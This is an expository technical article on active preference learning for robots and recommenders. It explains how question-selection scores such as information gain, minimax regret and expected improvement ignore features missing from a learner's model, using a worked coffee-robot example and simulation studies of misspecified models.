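# Asking the right questions when the learner's model of human preferences leaves out something that matters

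## How a learner chooses questions, and what a missing feature is

Active preference learning is a family of methods for learning what a person wants by asking questions, with a program choosing each question based on the answers so far. Roboticists use it to fit a robot's movements to the person it works for, and designers of recommender systems use it to narrow a catalogue of cars or flats down to one that suits the customer. The usual question is a comparison query, which shows two behaviours or products and asks which the person prefers. Most people find this easier than steering a robot arm through a whole movement by hand, but each answer gives the program very little information. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for these methods, puts the amount at one bit at most, as much as one learns from a fair coin flip. The person may lose patience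 after perhaps ten questions, so the choice of question matters a good deal.

Methods for choosing good questions all work from a list of things the person might care about, which somebody or something has to draw up beforehand. The learner will not ask about anything missing from the list, however much it matters to the person. The reason lies in how a learner represents a person's wishes and how it ranks the questions it could ask.

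### Rewards, weights and beliefs

A reward function gives every behaviour a number, higher for behaviour that the person likes better. Most work in this field builds the number from reward features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as a carried mug's distance to a laptop or its height above the table. Let $\Phi_i(\xi)$ be the total of feature $i$ along the path $\xi$. The reward is then a weighted sum,

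$$R_w(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + w_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_k\Phi_k(\xi),$$

in which each weight $w_i$ sets how much a feature counts, and in which direction. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this form for a robot arm that carries coffee across a cluttered table. They allow the features to come from an engineer, from training, or from a language model prompted with a description of the task. Once the list of features stands, learning what the person wants comes down to learning $k$ numbers. The hypothesis space is the set of all reward functions that the learner can represent, which here means all those it can reach by changing the weights.

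Since the learner does not know the person's weights, it keeps a belief $b(w)$, a probability distribution over weight vectors. When it asks a question $q$ and receives the answer $a$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(w) \propto b(w)\,P(a \mid w, q).$$

The update rule raises the probability of weights that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of weights that made it unlikely. It only redistributes probability within the hypothesis space.

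The term $P(a \mid w, q)$ requires a model of how people answer. The common one assumes that people usually pick the option with the higher reward, and slip more often when the two are close:

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R_w(A) - R_w(B)]}}$$

When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random; when it is large, they almost never pick the worse option. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, estimated $\beta$ from a few real users who judged simulated driving. The average was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when the questions also asked users to name the feature behind their preference. For two options half a unit of reward apart, a person picks the better one 69 per cent of the time at 1.6 and 94 per cent at 5.65. Basu and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arose because the paired behaviours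 differed in fewer features when the questions also asked for a feature, which would mean that $\beta$ depends on the question as well as the person.

### Three scores for a question

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) notes that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, which in practice makes it infeasible for all but tiny problems. Learners therefore choose one question at a time. They score every candidate question against their current belief, ask the highest-scoring one, update the belief and repeat. Researchers differ over what the score should reward.

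**Information gain** rewards knowledge of the weights. It is the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about $w$ from one answer:

$$IG(q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_a[H(w \mid a)] = H(a) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(a \mid w)].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The right-hand form subtracts the uncertainty the person would have in answering from the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the need for the second term with a robot that picks up plates and does not know how fast the person wants it to move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot only tries to cut the range in half, it will ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and nobody can tell those apart. Volume removal, an older score that measures how much of the belief an answer is expected to rule out, has the same weakness. Bıyık and colleagues prove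 that a pair of identical behaviours achieves its maximum. The same pair scores zero under information gain.

**Minimax regret** rewards protection against the worst case. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learner's choice instead of the best one. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, who work on product recommendation, write $W$ for the set of weights that the answers so far leave open. In the notation above, their definitions are

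$$MR(\xi; W) = \max_{w \in W}\,\max_{\xi'}\,[R_w(\xi') - R_w(\xi)], \qquad MMR(W) = \min_{\xi} MR(\xi; W).$$

The first quantity is the most the person could lose if the learner settled on $\xi$. The second is the smallest such loss that the learner can guarantee. The more a question's answers reduce this guaranteed loss, the better the question. Checking every question this way takes a lot of computation, so Boutilier and colleagues instead build questions from the option that is currently safest and the alternative against which it could lose the most.

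Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, carried the idea over to robot motion. Their learner searches for two weight vectors, both plausible given the answers so far, such that the best path under either would be a poor one under the other, and it shows the person those two paths. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, give a quantity to maximise that amounts to

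$$b(w^A)\,b(w^B)\,[L(w^A, \xi^B) + L(w^B, \xi^A)],$$

where $\xi^A$ and $\xi^B$ are the best paths under $w^A$ and $w^B$, and $L(w, \xi)$ is the regret of taking path $\xi$ when the person's true weights are $w$. (Wilde and colleagues themselves measure regret as a ratio of costs.)

**Expected improvement**, which economists and decision analysts know as the expected value of information, replaces the worst case with an average. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it as the expected reward of the best choice after the answer, less the expected reward of the best choice now:

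$$EVOI(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\max_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim b_a}[R_w(\xi)] \;-\; \max_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}[R_w(\xi)],$$

with $b_a$ the belief after answer $a$. If no possible answer would change what the learner does, the question is worth nothing. The score also helps with when to ask. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, have a robot interrupt its task with a question only when the value of the best one passes a threshold. The threshold stands in for the price of the person's attention, though in practice they tune it until the robot asks about as often as they want.

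Minimax regret and expected improvement are both forms of decision-relevant query selection, in which the learner chooses questions by how much the answers would improve its choice of behaviour.

### Why some weights are not worth learning

An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. A robot carrying a mug of coffee can take a short route over a laptop or a detour that lowers the reward by 1. The learner thinks passing over the laptop is equally likely to lower the reward by 0 or by 10. It thinks passing the stove is equally likely to lower the reward by 1 or by 5, but neither route goes near the stove. The learner can ask the person to compare these two routes. Or it can settle the stove question by asking them to compare two routes in another kitchen, one that passes the stove and one that avoids it but lowers the reward by 3. The person answers without mistakes.

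| Question | Information gain | Worst-case regret, before and after | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the laptop | 1 bit | 1, then 0 | 0.5 |
| About the stove | 1 bit | 1, then 1 | 0 |

Without asking a question, the robot takes the detour, which has an expected reward of −1, compared with −5 for the short route. If it asks about the laptop, it can take the short route in the half of cases where the person does not mind, which raises the expected reward to −0.5. Asking about the stove does not change the robot's route in this kitchen, but the two questions have the same information gain.

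Exact weights are often unnecessary for the same reason. Any laptop cost above 1 makes the robot take the detour, so a learner that keeps asking questions to tell 10 from 50 wastes the person's time. Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 random weight vectors in a driving simulator and found that the errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting paths clustered at a few values. They compared their regret rule with information gain, using simulated users. On a driving task with four features, the two performed about equally well. On a task with 19 weights, a mobile robot had to learn which areas of a building its user wanted it to cross or avoid. The regret rule found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight. Path error is the extra cost of the learned path as a share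 of the best path's cost. Both rules estimated the weights equally badly, so the regret rule did not need accurate weights to find good paths.

Older experiments gave similar results. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) tested a learner on randomly generated decision problems. The learner reached a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions, less than one per unknown reward parameter, but needed more questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

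The saving applies only to the decisions the learner has in view. When Wilde and colleagues moved their mobile robot to new start and goal points, success on the old route did not predict success on the new one, because each weight concerned one patch of floor. Ellis and colleagues address this by letting the designer specify which behaviour matters, including behaviour in the place where the robot will eventually work. They score each question by how much it brings the plausible reward functions into agreement on that behaviour. Information gain over all the weights is a special case of their formula. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) applies a related idea to medicine. A clinician compares outcomes for a patient, and the method picks the comparison that is most informative about the share of similar patients who would prefer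 the treatment, since that share alone determines the best policy.

### Four ways for a learner to be wrong

When a robot still misbehaves after asking its questions, the fault may be in an answer, a weight or the list of features. The remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish four conditions.

A *noisy answer* is a mistake in reporting a preference. For example, a person comparing two routes for the mug might glance at a phone and pick the route over the laptop, which they would hate. The relevant feature is on the learner's list, and the weight the person gives it hasn't changed. The rationality parameter allows for such mistakes, and a few more comparisons will usually outweigh this one.

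An *irrelevant feature* is on the learner's list but should have a weight of zero. Merker and colleagues give the example of an apple on the table beside the laptop. The robot can measure its distance to the apple, but the person does not care about that distance. If the arm happened to stay far from the apple in all of the person's demonstrations, the learner may conclude that it should keep away from apples.

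An *underspecified feature* is one the learner has, but past teaching gave little information about its weight. In the same kitchen, the person takes care to keep the mug off the laptop while guiding the arm, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a human. The learner can represent the distance to the human, but has poor evidence about how much it matters and may even be confidently wrong. Good question selection is best suited to this case, because the learner can show two routes that differ mainly in that distance and ask which one the person prefers. Merker and colleagues have a method that finds such features and steers the questions towards them.

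A *missing feature* is something the person cares about that none of the learner's reward features expresses. Say a robot is clearing the supper table while a child sleeps in the next room, and the person wants it done quietly. The robot's features are speed, height above the table and distance to obstacles. None of these measures loudness, so no choice of weights can directly reward quietness. If the person keeps choosing the quieter of two routes, the learner has to attribute those choices to something else, most likely speed. Moving slowly may keep the robot quiet for a while, but it won't help when the robot picks up a stack of pans that clatters at any speed.

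Many answer models do not distinguish a missing feature from noise. Wilde and colleagues say a user might depart from their cost function because the two paths are too similar or because the user is considering features that are not in the model. They model both with a single error probability, which is a sensible simplification if the aim is to keep the learner from trusting any one answer too much. But it treats a person who has a consistent reason that the robot cannot represent as someone who makes occasional mistakes. Asking more questions helps correct for occasional mistakes, but it does not add a missing feature, such as loudness, to the robot's model.

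A learner's hypothesis space is misspecified when no hypothesis in it matches what the person wants. Tracking uncertainty carefully does not help. As *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) explains, such methods compare the hypotheses with one another without checking whether any is correct. All three scores have this problem because each averages or maximises over weights for the features on the list, so none of them will reveal a missing feature. A learner can end with a narrow belief, a worst-case regret of zero and no question left that seems worth asking, and still wake the child.

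## A coffee-carrying robot that never asks about the person

The numbers in this example are invented, and small enough to check by hand. A robot arm carries coffee across a kitchen, past a laptop and past the person who asked for the coffee. Its learner has two reward features, speed $e$ and clearance from the laptop $l$, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores a route by

$$R_w = w\,e + (1-w)\,l.$$

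The learner considers only two values of $w$ and thinks them equally likely. At 0.8 the person mainly wants the coffee soon, and at 0.2 they mainly want the laptop to stay dry. This person does mainly want the coffee soon, but they also dislike having hot liquid pass close to them. Their true reward is

$$R^* = 0.8\,e + 0.2\,l + p,$$

where $p$, clearance from the person, is a missing feature. A designer could easily leave it out. In one test case in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the learner for a robot arm had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop, but none for the distance to the person's body.

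The robot can take three routes:

| Route | $e$ | $l$ | $p$ | Reward if $w=0.8$ | Reward if $w=0.2$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast, close to laptop and person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B: slow, clear of the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C: almost as fast as A, clear of the person | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0.792 | 0.198 | 1.792 |

Route C is by far the best for the person, but the learner will never choose it, even if it considers every weight $w$ between 0 and 1. A scores higher than C for any $w$ above zero, and B scores highest when $w$ is zero.

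### One question and the learner is finished

Before it asks anything, the learner could lose up to 0.6 by choosing route A (if $w$ is 0.2) or route B (if $w$ is 0.8), and up to 0.602 by choosing route C. The minimax regret, which is the smallest of these worst-case losses, is therefore 0.6.

It asks the person to compare A with B. The two hypotheses predict opposite answers, so an error-free answer rules one of them out. The person picks A, which is worth 0.8 to them, while B is worth 0.2. The learner drops $w=0.2$, its minimax regret falls from 0.6 to 0, and the robot takes A. Under the learner's model, the expected reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 and no further question could raise it.

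The true regret of taking A is $1.792 - 0.8 = 0.992$. The person answered honestly, and the learner correctly inferred how they weigh its two features, speed and the laptop, at 0.8 to 0.2.

### The question it does not ask

Asking the person to compare A with C would show what the learner's model is missing. The two routes are almost equally fast and neither keeps clear of the laptop, but only C keeps the coffee away from the person, so the person would pick C. Both hypotheses predict A instead, because it scores 0.8 to C's 0.792 under one and 0.2 to 0.198 under the other. If the learner assumes that people answer without mistakes, it is certain of the answer before it asks, so information gain, regret reduction and expected improvement are all zero.

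Allowing for mistakes changes this very little. With a rationality parameter of 10, the scores come out as follows:

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.975 | 0.2985 |
| B or C | 0.974 | 0.2985 |
| A or C | 0.00016 | 0.0045 |

By the learner's estimate, the helpful question has about 1/6,000 the information gain of the best one. The middle row shows that the robot can offer a route, have the person choose it, and still take a different one. A learner might well ask the person to choose between B and C, since that question is nearly as good as A or B. The person picks C because it keeps the coffee away from them. The learner takes this as a preference for speed, concludes that $w$ is 0.8 and sends the robot along A.

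The scores also don't depend on how much the person minds. Suppose the weight on $p$ is $v$ instead of 1. The true regret of taking A is then $v - 0.008$ for any $v$ above 0.008, so at $v = 100$ the person loses 99.992. The information gain of A or C is 0.00016 bits whatever $v$ is, because $v$ isn't in the calculation.

Adding clearance from the person to the learner's list of features can change what the robot does, even if the learner thinks clearance is unlikely to matter. Say the learner knows that $w$ is 0.8 and gives a 1% chance that clearance has a weight of 1, and otherwise a weight of 0. Route C then has an expected reward of $0.792 + 0.01 = 0.802$, more than A's 0.8, so the robot takes C without asking. A question would be useful if C's speed were 0.5 and the weight were equally likely to be 0 or 1. C's expected reward would then be 0.9, and knowing the weight before choosing a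 route would raise the robot's expected reward to 1.1. The question would therefore be worth 0.2 to this learner, while a learner without the feature would give it no value.

### Why the score is exactly zero

Because A and C differ slightly in speed, comparing them still has a little value when answers are noisy. If two behaviours match on every modelled feature, comparing them provably has no value.

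Let $\xi$ and $\xi'$ be two behaviours with $\Phi_i(\xi) = \Phi_i(\xi')$ for every feature $i$ on the learner's list. They may differ in any way that the list does not cover. For every weight vector $w$,

$$R_w(\xi) - R_w(\xi') = \sum_i w_i\,[\Phi_i(\xi) - \Phi_i(\xi')] = 0.$$

The answer model depends on $w$ only through this difference. Each answer $a$ therefore has the same probability under every hypothesis, $P(a \mid w, q) = P(a \mid q)$, which is one half in the usual model. Bayes' rule then gives

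$$b'(w) = \frac{b(w)\,P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid q)} = b(w).$$

The belief after either answer is the belief before it, and the three scores follow:

- Information gain is $H(w) - H(w) = 0$.
- Expected improvement is the expected reward of the best choice under $b$, less the same quantity, so it is 0.
- An answer shrinks the set $W$ of open weights only by ruling out weights that make the chosen option worse than the other. No weight does so here. $W$ stays as it was, and so do the minimax regret and the behaviour that achieves it.

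The argument holds for any reward that the learner computes from its features, whether with a weighted sum or a neural network, as long as both behaviours have the same feature values. It also holds when the learner has no explicit list of features. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, for example, gives each combination of a situation and an action its own reward. If the description of a situation does not record where the person is standing, passing close to them and passing at a distance share one reward, and no question about that reward can distinguish them.

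For pairs that are nearly alike, the information gain is small in a predictable way. To a good approximation it is

$$IG(q) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{8 \ln 2}\,\mathrm{Var}_w[R_w(\xi) - R_w(\xi')],$$

where the variance measures how much the hypotheses disagree about the size of the gap between the two options. For A and C the gap is 0.008 under one hypothesis and 0.002 under the other. The variance is 0.000009, which gives the 0.00016 bits in the table. Since the variance goes with the square of the gap, halving the difference in the modelled features cuts the information to a quarter. So the more cleanly a question isolates the missing feature, the lower it scores.

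Merker and colleagues study a robot that can tell the person which features to concentrate on when answering. The answer model then assumes the person ignores all the others, and the researchers note that comparing two movements that agree on the named features also yields no information. In their case, the designers switch features off on purpose and can switch them back on, which isn't possible for a feature the model lacks.

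Volume removal is a partial exception. Bıyık and colleagues found that it prefers pairs that look identical to the learner, so it could ask about clearance from the person by accident. The answer would not change the learner's beliefs, though, because the proof still applies.

Designers outside preference learning for robot arms also assign zero value to questions whose answers would not change what the system does. The exploring robot in *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (2020), which can ask for only a few labels, gives a score of zero to a label that would not lead it to a different path. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for software assistants that decide when to act and when to ask, counts a question as informative if the answer would change what the assistant does or what it has permission to do. It adds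 that a question with no information value may still be polite or help the relationship.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies expected improvement to assistants built on language models. The assistant assigns probabilities to possible user intents, has a language model simulate how a person with each intent would answer, and asks the question with the highest value after a penalty for asking, if that value is positive. The intents may be much richer than two numbers for speed and clearance, but if none of them concerns hot coffee near the body, the simulated answers to a question about it should not differ between intents, and the assistant has no reason to ask.

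### Honest answers, wrong lesson

Suppose the robot's first question includes a fourth route, D, with $(e, l, p) = (0, 1, 1)$. Route D is slow and keeps clear of both the laptop and the person. The robot can demonstrate it in a test kitchen but cannot use it in the real one. Comparing A with D, the person picks D, which is worth $0.2 + 1 = 1.2$ to them, while A is worth 0.8.

To the learner, D is the same as B, because both have a speed of 0 and a laptop clearance of 1. It therefore takes a preference for D over A to mean that the person cares more about the laptop than about speed, and it settles on $w = 0.2$. Its minimax regret drops from 0.6 to 0, just as before. In the real kitchen, the robot takes B, which moves slowly around the laptop and passes close to the person. The true reward is 0.2 and the true regret is 1.592. If the robot had asked nothing and tossed a coin between A and B,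 its average regret would have been 1.292, so the question made things worse.

Allowing for noise in the person's answers does not prevent the learner's error here. With a rationality of 10, the learner is 99.75 per cent sure that $w=0.2$ after one answer. The person did not answer by mistake either. If they choose with the same rationality according to their true reward, they pick D 98 per cent of the time. The learner's model leaves out the real cause of this preference, so the learner confidently adopts the only explanation it has.

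If the robot asks both questions, the person picks A over B and then D over A. A learner that assumes perfect answers has no hypothesis left, since $w=0.8$ contradicts the second answer and $w=0.2$ contradicts the first. For a learner that allows for mistakes, the two answers cancel exactly, and its belief returns to even odds. It would treat one answer as a mistake, though the person answered both carefully. Such contradictions suggest that something is missing, and a learner can look for answers that none of its hypotheses explains well.

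Even if someone forces the robot to ask the person to choose between A and C, the answer misleads it. The person picks C. With a rationality of 10, that answer had a probability of 0.480 under $w=0.8$ and 0.495 under $w=0.2$, because someone who cares a lot about speed would mind the slightly slower route a little more. The belief in $w=0.2$ therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.508. Because A and B were tied, this small change is enough to make the robot prefer B. After a hundred identical answers, the learner is 96 per cent sure that the person mainly cares about the laptop, and the robot still prefers B, the route the person likes least.

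The damage depends on the answer model. Wilde and colleagues use a single error probability, 0.15 in their simulations, however close the two options are. C then has a probability of 0.15 under both hypotheses, so a hundred answers leave the learner's belief unchanged. That is better than drifting the wrong way, but the learner gets no closer to C. Getting the robot to ask the right question is not enough, because the learner also needs a feature that can explain the answer.

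### What a regret of zero guarantees

Minimax regret is attractive partly because it comes with a guarantee. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* states that if the learner's minimax regret is $\delta$, no other behaviour can beat the chosen one by more than $\delta$ under any reward function in the feasible set, meaning those that fit the prior bounds and the answers so far. In the coffee example $\delta$ is 0, yet C beats A by 0.992 under the person's true reward function $R^*$. This does not violate the guarantee, because $R^*$ was never in the feasible set.

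This matters because learners use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking questions. The elicitation procedure in that paper runs until minimax regret has fallen to an acceptable level. Regan and Boutilier also report true regret, which they can calculate because they made up the reward functions for their simulations. They point out that true regret is not available in practice, so in a real kitchen nobody could compare the learner's 0 with the person's 0.992.

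An engineer reading the log of questions would see nothing odd either, because a good learner leaves many questions unasked. On Regan and Boutilier's randomly generated problems, their regret-based rule finished with 67.8 per cent of the initial total width of the ranges in which each reward number might lie. A rule that always halved the widest range got this down to 15.6 per cent, but it reduced regret more slowly. On a problem about sharing resources between two servers, the regret-based rule asked about only 12 per cent of the 900 combinations of situation and action. Leaving questions out saves the user's time, but a log with no question about the person's distance looks the same whether the learner calculated that the distance was irrelevant or had no means of representing it.

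Stopping rules based on information have the same weakness. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example to reflect the time it takes to answer, and prove that a robot using information gain should stop if and only if the best remaining question has a negative net value. In the example, with a rationality of 10, the most informative question after the person picks A over B is the same question again, which would yield about 0.02 bits. Comparing A with C would yield less than two millionths of a bit. If the penalty per question is higher than about 0.02 bits, the robot stops after one answer.

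Ellis and colleagues openly state the assumption behind their method. Because the true reward function is unknown, the method uses the learner's hypotheses in its place, and once those agree, further queries are "no longer helpful". For this to work, the best reward function the learner can represent has to predict the person's answer to every question about as well as the true one does. They call this assumption mild, and it may be for a well-chosen list of features. In the coffee example it fails badly on one question. The true reward makes C over A nearly certain at a rationality of 10, while the better hypothesis gives that answer a 48 per cent chance. The main advantage of their method is that it can choose questions with the robot's eventual kitchen in mind, but that would not help here, because every hypothesis ignores clearance from the person in that kitchen too.

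### Where the argument gives way

In the example, the missing feature varies independently of the others, but often it doesn't. Suppose the laptop sits on the person's knees, so that every route clears both or neither and $p = l$. The true reward becomes $0.8e + 1.2l$, which a weight of $w = 0.4$ would represent exactly, up to scale. The robot's options are A and D. The person picks D, the learner infers $w=0.2$, the robot takes D, and the true regret is zero. The same answer and inference that caused the problem earlier work here because laptop clearance stands in for clearance from the person, and they will keep working only while the laptop stays on the person's knees.

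So a missing feature does not always do harm, and a learner can pass every test in the kitchen where it learned. The assumption Ellis and colleagues make holds in that kitchen but fails in the next one. Modelling more features makes it more likely that one of them will substitute for the missing one, but also that the learner will have a plausible but wrong explanation for whatever the person chooses.

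Choosing questions at random only partly gets around the proof. With three routes, a random rule asks the person to choose between A and C one time in three, which gives them a chance to show what they care about. But the learner has no weight to adjust, so the answer doesn't help by itself. It may not even look strange. With a rationality of 10, the learner gave C over A a chance of nearly one half, so a single such answer looks like a coin toss. Ten in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 1,300, but a learner that assigns the question no value will not ask it ten times. The answers that do stand out come from comparing routes that also differ in the modelled features. After the person has picked A over B, the learner gives D over A a chance of only 1 in 200.

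Random questions can therefore leave evidence in the record that something other than the learner could use, though many of the questions are wasted. This offsets part of the advantage of choosing questions well. In the simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), the gap between active and random questions narrows as more features go missing.

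How much variation the person sees also depends on which behaviours the robot can show. Wilde and colleagues consider only paths that are optimal for some weights, which rules out C. On their driving task, the regret rule chose among pairs drawn from 200 such paths, whereas the competing information-gain rule chose among 500,000 pairs of random paths, which could include something like C. Simulated users gave the answer that matched their own reward function 94 per cent of the time under the regret rule and 84 per cent under information gain, since paths that are best for different people tend to be easy to tell apart. But restricting the paths this way also means that the person never sees a behaviour that is best only because of a missing feature.

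*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a reason to narrow the choice further. It finds that learners often waste feedback by asking about behaviour that the robot's current policy is unlikely to produce, and that they learn much faster when they ask about what the policy has recently done. This makes sense for a robot that already behaves roughly as the person wants. But a coffee robot that had settled on A would ask about small variations on A, nearly all of which carry the cup close to the person. The person could answer many of these questions without ever seeing the route they want.

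## Simulated learners with features removed

The coffee example had one hidden feature and three routes, chosen to make the failure easy to see. Researchers simulate people to find out how missing features hurt learning more generally. They write down a reward function, have a program answer questions according to it, hide some of the function's features from the learner, and then check what the learner got wrong.

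### Moral choices with attributes missing

The 2024 simulations in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* grew out of research on choices such as which of two patients should get a kidney. In one such study, people compared patients by their weekly working hours, the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents and their time on the waiting list. Methods for learning such preferences usually assume that the learner has all the information the person uses. The simulations tested what happens when the learner is missing some of that information.

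Each setting had 50 simulated agents. An agent had a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of 3 to 15 features, and the features took values from 1 to 10. The agent preferred whichever case had the higher weighted sum of feature values. The learner asked the agent to compare 5 to 50 pairs of cases, fitted its own weights to the answers, and predicted the agent's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, half of which it would get right by guessing.

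The baseline asked random questions. The two active methods chose each question from 1,000 random pairs. One used the version space (the set of weights that fit the answers so far) and asked about the pair that its current weights scored most nearly equal. The other was Bayesian and asked about the pair with the highest information gain. When the learner could see every feature and the agents answered consistently, both active methods beat random questions throughout.

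The researchers then let the agents use features that the learner could not see. As the share of missing features grew, accuracy after 30 comparisons fell and both active methods' lead over random questions shrank.

A rough calculation shows why the lead has to shrink. Suppose ten features matter equally and vary independently, and the learner has found the weights of all the visible ones exactly. If the visible features account for a share $s$ of the variation in reward, the learner predicts a choice correctly with a probability of about

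$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

| Hidden features out of ten | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 8 | 65% |

Better questions can get the learner to this ceiling sooner but can't raise it. With five features hidden, a learner that asks random questions and reaches 70 per cent is at most five percentage points behind any other learner.

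The missing features also make the answers harder to learn from. If they vary independently of the visible ones, they act as noise. In these simulations, one hidden feature typically disturbs a comparison about as much as random noise with a standard deviation of 2.3, and five hidden features about as much as noise of 5.2. In the researchers' tests of random noise, the Bayesian method beat random questions after as few as 20 comparisons at a standard deviation of 2, while the version-space method lost its advantage as the noise grew. So it makes sense that an active learner keeps much of its advantage when one feature in fifteen is missing and little of it when most are.

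In the study, active questions' lead over random ones narrowed when features were missing, but it did not reverse. Active questions sometimes did worse than random ones under a different mismatch, where agents decided by a short chain of if-then rules that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. When these agents had few features, both active methods did about as well as random questions or worse.

### When chosen questions do worse than random ones

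Statisticians have studied this reversal since at least 2005 as active learning with a misspecified model. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, list omitted variables among the common causes of misspecification. They point out that a wrong model harms an active learner in two ways, because the learner uses it both to interpret data and to decide which data to collect.

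Their analysis splits the learner's average error in use into three parts. Let $f^*$ be the true relation between inputs and answers, $\bar f$ the closest that the model can come to it, and $\hat f$ what the learner ends up with. The average runs over the situations that the learner will meet in use:

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)].$$

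The first term on the right is the model's misfit, which no data can reduce. The second is the learner's distance from the best its model can do. The third is positive when these two errors tend to point the same way and negative when they partly cancel.

One of their test cases can be worked through by hand. The true relation is the curve $y = 1 + 2x - 0.5x^2$, and the learner can only fit a straight line, so the squared term stands in for a missing feature. Suppose $x$ runs from −2 to 2 and every value is equally common in use. If the relation were a straight line, the best places to measure would be the two ends, where a small change in slope shows up most. A learner that chooses measurements by information gain therefore measures at −2 and 2, finds values of about −5 and 3, and fits the line $y = -1 + 2x$. That line is right at both ends and too low by 2 in the middle.

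With enough measurements at random points, the learner would instead arrive at the line $y = 0.33 + 2x$. That line has a mean squared error of 0.36, all from the model's misfit. The line through the two ends has an error of 2.13, about six times as much, because the second term adds 1.78 (the third is zero here). Further measurements at the ends would only confirm the bad line, because it already fits everything the learner has measured.

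Chosen data do worse than random data when the selection method leads the learner to cases where the missing part of the model has an unusual effect. This explains why, in the moral-preference simulations, chosen data did not do worse than random data when features were missing. If the hidden features vary independently of the visible ones, their average effect is the same whichever questions the learner asks, so unusual questions don't bias the weights.

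Real attributes are seldom independent of one another. Suppose a learner's data include how many years of life each patient would gain but not the patient's age, and the person answering favours young patients for reasons other than life years gained. Pairs that differ by forty years of life gained are informative about the weight on life years, but they nearly always compare a young patient with an old one. The learner attributes the preference for youth to life years, and so gives life years too much weight in ordinary pairs, where the patients are about the same age. A random sample of ordinary pairs would not have caused this error.

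Tang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the error that multiplies the model's worst misfit by a factor for unrepresentative data. The factor is the largest ratio of how often a situation comes up in use to how often it comes up in training. If a learner shows people some kind of behaviour a tenth as often as the robot will meet it, the factor is at least 10. The derivation assumes that every possible question has some chance of being asked, so it does not cover a learner that never asks about clearance from the person. Tang and colleagues leave open how close real errors come to the limit.

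Their experiments suggest that more representative data do not always make a learner more accurate. In a simulated task where a learner with a wrong model had to locate signal sources, the error of the ordinary information-gain rule rose slightly even as its measurements became more representative. They suspect that the measurements pushed the learner's estimate in the direction in which the model was already wrong. The rule they designed to avoid this had the lowest error on this task, although its measurements were the least representative.

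Choosing questions by information gain can work worse than choosing them at random, even when the learner's model has every feature. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, study assistive robots, with exoskeletons (wearable machines that help people move) as a main example. The learner has to find out how the machine's settings affect the wearer's body and how much the wearer cares about each effect. In simulations with eight measured outcomes, reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10 per cent took 958 random questions or 563 information-gain questions. At the highest number of outcomes tested, however, information gain needed more questions than random choice. Park and Collins think this is because information gain selects questions from parts of the space where the learner has hardly any data, and where its hypotheses disagree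 only because each extrapolates differently. Their own rule, which also counts what a question teaches about the wearer's body, needed 413 questions with eight outcomes and kept its advantage as the number of outcomes grew.

### The reply that a flexible model needs no list

A natural objection is that features go missing only because engineers write short lists of them. A neural network that learned the reward from the robot's measurements could build its own features, without needing a list.

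A flexible model can make up for a missing feature if that feature is a combination of others it already has. For example, a person may give more weight to a patient's dependents if the patient is young. A weighted sum of age and dependents can't express that, but a flexible model can learn the combination from the two numbers. Park and Collins found that a learner with a linear reward model stopped improving while its error was still above 10 per cent, whereas one with a Gaussian process, a model that can fit almost any smooth curve, kept getting better. The Gaussian process learner also worked for simulated users whose rewards came from quite different families of functions, with errors between 6.4 and 7.7 per cent after 1,000 questions.

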